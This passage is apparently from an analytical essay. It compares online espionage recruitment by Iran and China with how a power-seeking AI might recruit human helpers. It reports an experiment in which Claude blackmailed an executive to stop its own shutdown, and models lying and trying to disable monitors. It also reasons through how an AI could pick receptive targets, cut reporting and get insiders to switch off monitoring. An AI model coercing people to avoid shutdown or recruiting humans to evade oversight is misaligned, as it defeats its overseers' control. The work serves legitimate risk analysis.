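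Most of the allegations remain untested. Shalev writes that most of the eight people sentenced had been charged with contact with a foreign agent, a lesser offense than espionage. The heaviest sentence was 13 and a half years, after a plea bargain. The next heaviest, 11 years, went to a student from the Golan Heights who reported tank movements at his father's request, which is closer to recruitment by a relative than to a job from a stranger.

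The suspects have ranged from a 13-year-old boy asked to photograph an air-defence battery to a man of 72, but most were young. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises a Haaretz investigation into at least 70 arrests, which found that nearly all the suspects came from poor or marginalised backgrounds. None appeared to have acted from ideology. Recruiters had found nearly all of them on social media, especially Telegram, and paid them in cryptocurrency. Recruiters also join groups where Israelis look for freelance work, according to Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran*. A few people still volunteer. Ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash* reports that a man from the Golan Heights contacted Iran himself.

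Payments varied widely. Fox News reports that a network of seven people received about $300,000, while an air-defence reservist allegedly received $1,000. One soldier received $21 and had spent a year and a half in prison.

### What people agreed to do, and where they stopped

An indictment of 6 December 2026 gives an unusually detailed picture of such work. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* describes the charges against five of them, aged 19 to 22. An acquaintance in Ukraine had offered one of them, a student, work watching people suspected of theft or infidelity. He brought in a soldier, who recruited two more men, and the student's girlfriend took part as well. Their instructions came from somebody on Telegram called "Advokat auto". The indictment alleges the following:

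| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Watch the home of a researcher who studied Iran | The couple filmed the building, and the student received $400 |
| Bury bags of chlorine at two places | The student and the soldier buried two bags and sent a recording |
| Photograph the marina at Ashdod | The student did it from a rooftop |
| Film the naval base at Eilat | One man filmed the coast, but the operative was dissatisfied; a woman whom the soldier asked to repeat the job refused |
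| Photograph a balloon | The couple refused when they learned that it was at a military base |
| Photograph an airport | One man refused at first and told two of the others that this was clearly Iranian espionage |

Another defendant allegedly replied that they should ask for more money. The contact began in October and the police made their arrests in November, so the affair lasted two months at most.

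These people did not stop at any clear point. The couple would not photograph a balloon at a military base, but the soldier sent videos from inside his own. Refusing a task did not end the relationship. Only the woman in Eilat, who had not yet done anything for the operative, turned him down completely. She may have refused because she recognised the base at once, or because she had no earlier payments to explain.

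Other cases suggest that more dangerous requests produced fewer results. In *Iran's Israeli spy network*, Crissy (2026) describes a man from Ramat Gan accused of hiding money and burning vehicles for an Iranian operative. According to the indictment, he also agreed to consider an assassination. Another man allegedly followed a nuclear scientist as part of a plot to kill him. Seven young men from Jerusalem carried out missions for several months, and investigators say their main assignment was to murder a scientist and a mayor. None of them killed anyone, but the police arrested them all, so nobody can be sure how far they would have gone.

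The requests did not always escalate. Moti Maman, the 72-year-old, entered Iran twice and discussed assassinating the prime minister and other senior figures. Ynet's *Spies among us* reports that he told the Iranians the targets' guards made this impractical, and that they then discussed other attacks, including on mayors. Maman later told his interrogators that he did not know what he would have done if the Iranians had brought him a million dollars.

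Røseth describes a harsher sequence in Ukraine. Recruiters there often lure people into actions that seem unrelated to Russian intelligence, then use those actions to force them to continue.

Many single-use agents start without knowing whom they serve, as the student did if he believed the story about thieves and unfaithful partners. But the Israeli cases contain little evidence that learning the truth deterred people. Ynet reports that two boys aged 14 and 16, accused in August 2026 of photographing shopping malls and recruiting other minors, carried on after learning that their handler was connected to Tehran. If the allegations are right, the handlers in these cases got people to knowingly help an enemy state within weeks, though the help was usually of very little value.

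The recruits were unreliable too. One defendant admitted knowing that he was dealing with an Iranian but claimed he was only trying to "scam" him. The Jerusalem Post reports that a second man admitted forging a document for the first to send. The first man's claim is self-serving, but the forgery gives it some support. An operative who has never met his agents and judges them by the videos they send will struggle to tell when they are cheating.

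### Has any of this reached someone highly placed?

Haaretz found that none of the people in its investigation had access to classified information. Uri Bar-Joseph, a professor at Haifa University, told The Jerusalem Post that an attempt to recruit a well-integrated Israeli who had served in the army "most likely won't work". However, Ynet reports that those indicted later include reservists and career officers, though it does not say what information the officers could access.

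In July 2026 prosecutors charged a man who had served in a classified army unit. *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran* (Cohen and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that he kept in touch with someone who called himself an Iranian intelligence operative, tried to give him useful information, and was asked to recruit another soldier. His lawyer called it "an ill-conceived joke" and said that nobody had accused him of greed, according to JNS's *Israeli who served in secret IDF unit charged with espionage for Iran*. At most the case shows an attempt by someone who, like Mallory, had access only in the past.

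The clearest example of a serving insider comes from Greece and involves LinkedIn rather than Telegram. In February 2026 the authorities arrested a 54-year-old air force officer who confessed to spying for China. Militarnyi's *Spying for China* reports that he commanded a training unit for telecommunications and electronics, specialised in encrypted communications and had helped to modernise Greece's Patriot air-defence missiles. According to Sadana (2026), in *The 8 hours of testimony by the Wing Commander spy*, he said that a private company based in Malaysia first approached him through LinkedIn and that he had become involved "unknowingly and without intent".

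His account follows Aaltola's steps closely. To Vima reports that he began with geopolitical analyses for €500 to €600 each, then sent classified military documents for €5,000 a month in cryptocurrency. His handler also wanted weapon specifications and network access codes. A military court ordered him into pretrial detention, so the details had not yet been tested at trial.

How long this took is uncertain. Militarnyi suggests that the Chinese recruited him in 2024, when he began promoting his CV online, while To Vima dates the cooperation to 2025. AFP's *Greek air force officer detained for spying, with China named by media* (2026) cites reports that he told investigators the cooperation had begun only a few months earlier. His own account is also the main evidence that he was approached online. Investigators were also looking at a woman who may have contacted him first and at a defence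 consultancy that may have been the channel.

If his account is right, a highly placed man's betrayal did begin with a message that took little effort to send. But he also met his handler in person, at a restaurant in Piraeus and again in Athens and Beijing, just as Mallory went twice to Shanghai. In both cases the internet replaced the trade fair where an officer might once have met his target, but an officer still did much of the remaining work in person. None of the cases here shows a recruiter obtaining current secrets from a senior insider through messages and small payments alone.

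Online methods change the older benchmark more for some tasks than for others. A recruiter who wants a building filmed or a car burned can hire somebody within weeks for a few hundred dollars, and replace them if they are arrested. This has not made Iran's spying in Israel very effective; the Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy* judges that it does not compare in scale, scope or success with Israel's penetration of Iran. Online methods also make first contact with a thousand engineers much cheaper, but a recruiter who wants a particular engineer's drawings probably still has to spend months on the few who answer.

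The evidence on survival is weaker for online recruits than for any other group. Most of those described here lasted weeks or months, but they are known only because the police caught them. The first major Israeli case surfaced only in September 2024, so a recruit from that autumn who is still active would have lasted barely two years. The Greek officer might have lasted longer if a Western intelligence service had not reportedly noticed his transmissions and warned Athens.

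## Whether an AI system would face the same limits

An AI system that wanted human help could write to engineers and officials just as the recruiters on LinkedIn do, in any language and at any hour. The record of human spying offers some reassurance about this, but only if the following argument holds:

1. An AI system seeking power would need people with access to betray their duty knowingly.
2. Even rich and experienced intelligence services obtain this from very few people.
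3. What limits those services is that few people are willing and that asking risks exposure. Their officers are eloquent enough already.
4. So an AI system that could out-talk any officer would still recruit few traitors.

These steps are a reconstruction from the spying record rather than any one author's argument, but several authors support or attack parts of it.

The claim that intelligence services recruit few people has the most evidence, including the small number of known American recruits since 1947. But services also ask few people, partly because each request puts an officer at risk. An AI system might have less reason to limit its requests, so the low totals may not apply to it.

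### Whether it would need traitors at all

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. It thinks advanced AI could end this dependence, because a leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to him. A small group could also use AI to develop weapons without employing anyone who might expose the plan.

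Forethought is mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power, but it also considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims and later take power from him. He would know he was betraying his country but not whom he was helping, much like an agent recruited under a false flag. Both scenarios would require AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and governments and armies would need to have given it important work.

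AI systems have already received some of that access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, report that the Pentagon now runs AI models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. They argue that a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from what its makers or users intended, could leak information or commit sabotage as a human insider could. In tests, models have lied, tried to gain extra access and tried to disable the systems that monitored them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests may not show how models will behave in real use. Still, an AI system with direct access to the submarine drawings would not need to spend fourteen months trying to recruit Anna Reyl.

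Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, similarly likens the position of an AI system with access and some discretion to that of a trusted employee, although the system has none of the four motives recruiters look for. Graves also describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. Claude found that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In similar tests of 16 models from several companies, most showed some tendency to blackmail, though Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for a newer model.

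No real person received these threats, so the experiment measured only whether the models would try coercion. Coerced people make poor spies, but the fictional executive only had to cancel one shutdown, and a single act is much easier to coerce than years of espionage.

An AI system could also deceive people into helping it instead of recruiting traitors. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with AI models allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. However, later corrections reversed the false beliefs. Those beliefs also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, so the models changed beliefs more easily than behavior. Telling a model to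 say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting the theories, but a system already working against its makers might ignore that instruction.

For simple physical tasks, an AI system could hire strangers, as Iran's recruiters did when they paid young Israelis to film buildings. It could also get help from people who betray nobody. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) mentions the possibility that a misaligned AI system could influence the people who audit it. If an auditor honestly concludes that the system is safe, and a manager then gives it more access, they have made a mistake without committing treason. Intelligence services rarely have this option, because few officials have the authority to give secrets to a foreign government.

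Some tasks would still need a person. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, notes in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) that a human insider is often the only way into an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that if engineers build off-switches for AI systems, they will hide the details from those systems, so only people will be able to reveal them.

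But even these people need not be knowing traitors. A technician might unknowingly carry an infected drive into a secure room, and an engineer might mention the off-switch to a friend. The need for treason is clearest when the person can see the harm and has no authority to permit it, as when someone has noticed that an AI system is copying itself and understands what this means. A lie about the purpose of the copying might still work, but if it fails, the system needs that person to knowingly keep quiet. So the first step holds for some tasks, but probably for fewer as organisations give AI systems more access and more control over machines.

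### What the persuasion experiments measured

According to the argument, eloquence will not help an AI system much when it does need a traitor. The best evidence on AI eloquence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. For comparison, other participants chatted about something non-political. The median persuasive conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

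| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said, they narrowed but did not close the gap with the AI.

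The AI's advantage seems to have come from giving people more information, faster. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

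The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Giving away 21 pence is a much smaller act than treason. The donors were doing something legal and generous with money they had just received, and they could forget about it the next day. Agents risk prison and have to keep going for months or years, often while lying to their families. The effects in these experiments also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A recruiter would have to keep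 renewing the effect, though an AI system could keep that up.

The AI's advantage came from supplying facts, which is another reason for caution. It made an average of 37 factual claims per conversation. That many may help persuade someone who has never thought much about a policy, but an engineer who refuses to sell secrets usually knows enough about them already.

More worryingly, participants in the donation experiment rated the AI above the canvassers on commitment escalation, the use of small commitments to obtain larger ones. Recruiters apply the same principle when they first ask a target for the office telephone directory. The ratings are only impressions, though, and people whom the AI had persuaded may have rated it highly on everything.

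### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Officers usually cultivate a target for months before revealing what they want. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to this. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

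Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through such a conversation.

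This suggests that friendly hints in the background would not achieve much in recruitment. But the chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, whereas a recruiter steers the conversation, does favours and offers money. Participants in the experiment also did not have to break any rules.

A recruiter who makes an open pitch faces a different problem, because the pitch reveals the purpose of the earlier conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which some participants first read a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions. The card reduced the chatbot's effect on all 60 issues, by an estimated two points or more. Someone who realises that a new friend has been preparing them for treason has a much stronger reason to resist than those participants did.

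These results don't settle whether persuasive skill would produce more traitors, because they measure average changes and a recruiter needs only the rare person at the extreme. Suppose willingness to betray follows a bell curve and only the most willing person in 1,000 would agree. If one conversation moved everyone by 0.36 standard deviations, about three people in 1,000 would agree. With a shift of 0.034, about one more person in every 8,000 would agree.

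So a modest average effect could triple the number of traitors, if willingness to commit treason changed as easily as an opinion on economic policy. That is very doubtful, because most people have much firmer views about betraying their employer or country, and their fear of prison depends on the actual risk as well as on what a chatbot tells them. But nobody has measured how much persuasion can change people's willingness to commit treason, so the claim that greater skill "would add little" is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

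### Whether people would trust a machine

SCSP based its paper on workshops with serving and former intelligence officers and people from AI companies. SCSP expects AI systems to help officers with every stage of recruitment. They could search online posts for people who seem frustrated, then keep up hundreds of friendly conversations at once, which no officer could do. In one fictional example set in 2028, a system called MARA finds a government researcher who has posted anonymous doubts about national research policy. MARA exchanges messages with the researcher for a week, then a human officer takes over and arranges a meeting.

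SCSP has the officer take over because it thinks an algorithm cannot build the trust that leads someone to betray their country. It cites Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, who called the bond between agent and officer "uniquely stubbornly human". SCSP also warns that agents may stop cooperating if they discover they have risked their lives for a machine.

This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper, where SCSP writes that an AI system could chat with a potential agent for months until it had established trust, and that targets might come to see it as an understanding friend. If so, the system would already have done much of the work that SCSP reserves for humans. The paper does not report testing either claim.

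Experiments outside intelligence give some reason to doubt that people are wary of machines. In studies that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants debated questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. An AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) also reports that people were more open to opposing political views when they believed the arguments came from an AI, which they saw as more objective.

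Someone who is open to an AI system's arguments may still not trust it with their life. A potential agent wants to know whether the recruiter will pay, keep the secret and help if something goes wrong. An AI system with no government behind it might struggle to promise any of this convincingly. It could pretend to be a human officer from a real service, but then it would face the usual problems of a false flag. Kevin Mallory and the Greek air force officer both met their handlers in person, and an AI system might have to send a person to meetings like these.

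Mulligan is less certain than SCSP that persuasion must stay human. He thinks AI models already rival people at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings", and that a CIA officer could use one to prepare for a meeting or receive suggestions through a hidden earpiece. Both he and SCSP expect a lot from messages tailored to a target's personality, but tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and backgrounds had little effect in an experiment on political persuasion with more than 42,000 British participants, which Simon (2026) discusses in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Tailoring might matter more to a recruiter, who wants to know about a target's debts and grievances as well as his politics.

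Mulligan also expects AI to help security services catch spies. They could use it to search years of camera footage, follow suspected intelligence officers with small drones, and pick out a stranger who brushes past one of them in the street. They would still struggle to tell a paper cup with a memory card glued inside from ordinary litter. An AI system would avoid some of this surveillance because it has no physical presence on the street, but its human agents would still be exposed to it.

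Two other problems he raises would also make recruitment harder for an AI. Agents can use AI to invent convincing reports, photographs and documents, and a recruiter who never meets them has few ways to check. And as tailored persuasion becomes more common, people may have good reason to distrust anything they do not hear face to face. AI's skill at persuasion could therefore make people more suspicious of it, though the experiments so far show little sign of this.

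### A thousand approaches

Even if an AI system were no more persuasive than an officer, it could approach many more people. Whether this helps depends on how many of those who refuse report the approach. Suppose, for illustration, that one approach in 1,000 succeeds and that 5 per cent of the people who refuse tell the authorities. On average, there would be 999 refusals before the first success, and about 50 of them would be reported.

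The chance of a success before any report is even less encouraging for the recruiter. If *s* is the chance that an approach succeeds and *r* is the chance that a person who refuses reports it, the chance that a success comes first is:

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 2%

A refusal that goes unreported changes nothing, so the outcome depends only on successes and reports. Reports are about 50 times as common as successes, and the first report comes after about 20 approaches on average.

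This result matters only if one report is enough to stop the recruiter. If the authorities treat each report as an isolated scam, the system can simply continue. After 1,000 approaches it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and after 3,000 it has a 95 per cent chance. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many reports the authorities need before they see a pattern and stop it:

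| Reports needed to stop the recruiter | Chance of at least one success first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 50% |
| 100 | 86% |

An AI system could use a different name, story and language for each target, which would make the targets' reports harder to connect. But German intelligence linked 10,000 Chinese approaches, and security services can also use AI to look for patterns.

Scale also helps only when there are many suitable targets. Suppose only 200 people can switch off the monitoring at a particular data centre. At the same invented rates, an AI system that approached all of them would have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one willing person, and would cause about ten reports on average. Those reports would come from colleagues who probably share a security office, so somebody would be likely to connect the reports. A system that needed any one of 100,000 people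 would have a much better chance of success.

An AI system that was no more persuasive than an officer could still recruit more people if it were much better at choosing whom to ask. If better arguments raised the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, there would be about five reports before the first success instead of 50, and a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before any report. The system would get almost the same improvement if it left the success rate alone and reduced reporting from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It might do this by starting with harmless conversations and making the pitch only to people who seemed receptive. This possibility is a weakness in the last step of the argument, which is only about eloquence.

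An AI system would also face different consequences if someone reported its attempt to recruit them. A foreign service can survive the loss of a few officers. Graves notes that people can pause, copy and question an AI system in ways they cannot with a human officer, and can partly inspect what happens inside it. If a report reveals that a company's own model tried to recruit an employee, the company could shut down every copy it controls. Such a system might have more reason for caution than the KGB did. A system running on computers beyond the reach of those responsible for it would face less risk, and one posing as a Chinese consultant might not attract suspicion at all.

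An AI recruiter would first need people to reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an American election campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied to a chatbot's text messages. At that rate, a recruiter would have to contact nearly 59,000 people to start 1,000 conversations. Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. This would matter less for an AI system that employees already used at work. It could talk every day to the engineers it wanted to recruit, although their employer might also be able to read the conversations.

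Once it had a recruit, an AI system that needed help for one night would run much less risk of discovery than an intelligence service that wanted reports for years.

### People who offer to help

Among known American spies, more volunteered than were recruited, and an AI system would not have to approach volunteers. A chatbot is also easier to find than a foreign embassy. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week.

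The case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows that a chatbot can play a part in a serious crime without recruiting anybody. On Christmas morning in 2021, Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a nylon rope and a loaded crossbow. He was there for about two hours before the police spotted him, and he told an officer that he had come to kill the Queen. *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, 2023) reports that a chatbot "girlfriend" called Sarai had encouraged his plans. Chail pleaded guilty to a charge under the Treason Act, making threats to kill and possessing an offensive weapon. In October 2023 he was sentenced to nine years in prison and a further five on licence (supervised after release).

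Chail was not an agent of the chatbot, and nothing suggests that Sarai had any purpose of its own. Chail had not helped an adversary, so his crime was not treason in the wider sense used for spies. It is also hard to tell how much the encouragement mattered. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, said he had heard conflicting psychiatric evidence about Chail's mental state and would have to reach his own conclusions before sentencing.

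The secrecy is more relevant to recruitment. According to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*, Chail wrote that he had lied to everyone except Sarai. The chatbot encouraged him, and a police commander said that he told nobody else until just before the attack, when he posted a video. By the time members of the public called about it, the police had arrested him. The calculation about 1,000 approaches assumes that people who refuse an approach will sometimes report it, but in this case there was no approach to refuse or report.

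Someone with real access might also volunteer to help an AI system because of what they believe about AI. In advice for American officers who want to recruit people who work on AI, Mulligan writes that many of these people are conflicted about it, and that some care much more about its dangers than about rivalry with China. These worries would presumably make most of them less likely to help an AI system escape control. But a few might decide that it deserved their help, or that it would use power better than its owners, and they would need no more persuading than Tolkachev did.

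Most volunteers would be much less useful than that. Chail had no access to the Queen and had to climb a wall, and few chatbot users work near the computers that run the models. An AI system could encourage a willing volunteer to apply for a job with better access, as Cuba apparently did with Ana Montes, but the volunteer would have to wait for a vacancy and get through the interviews.
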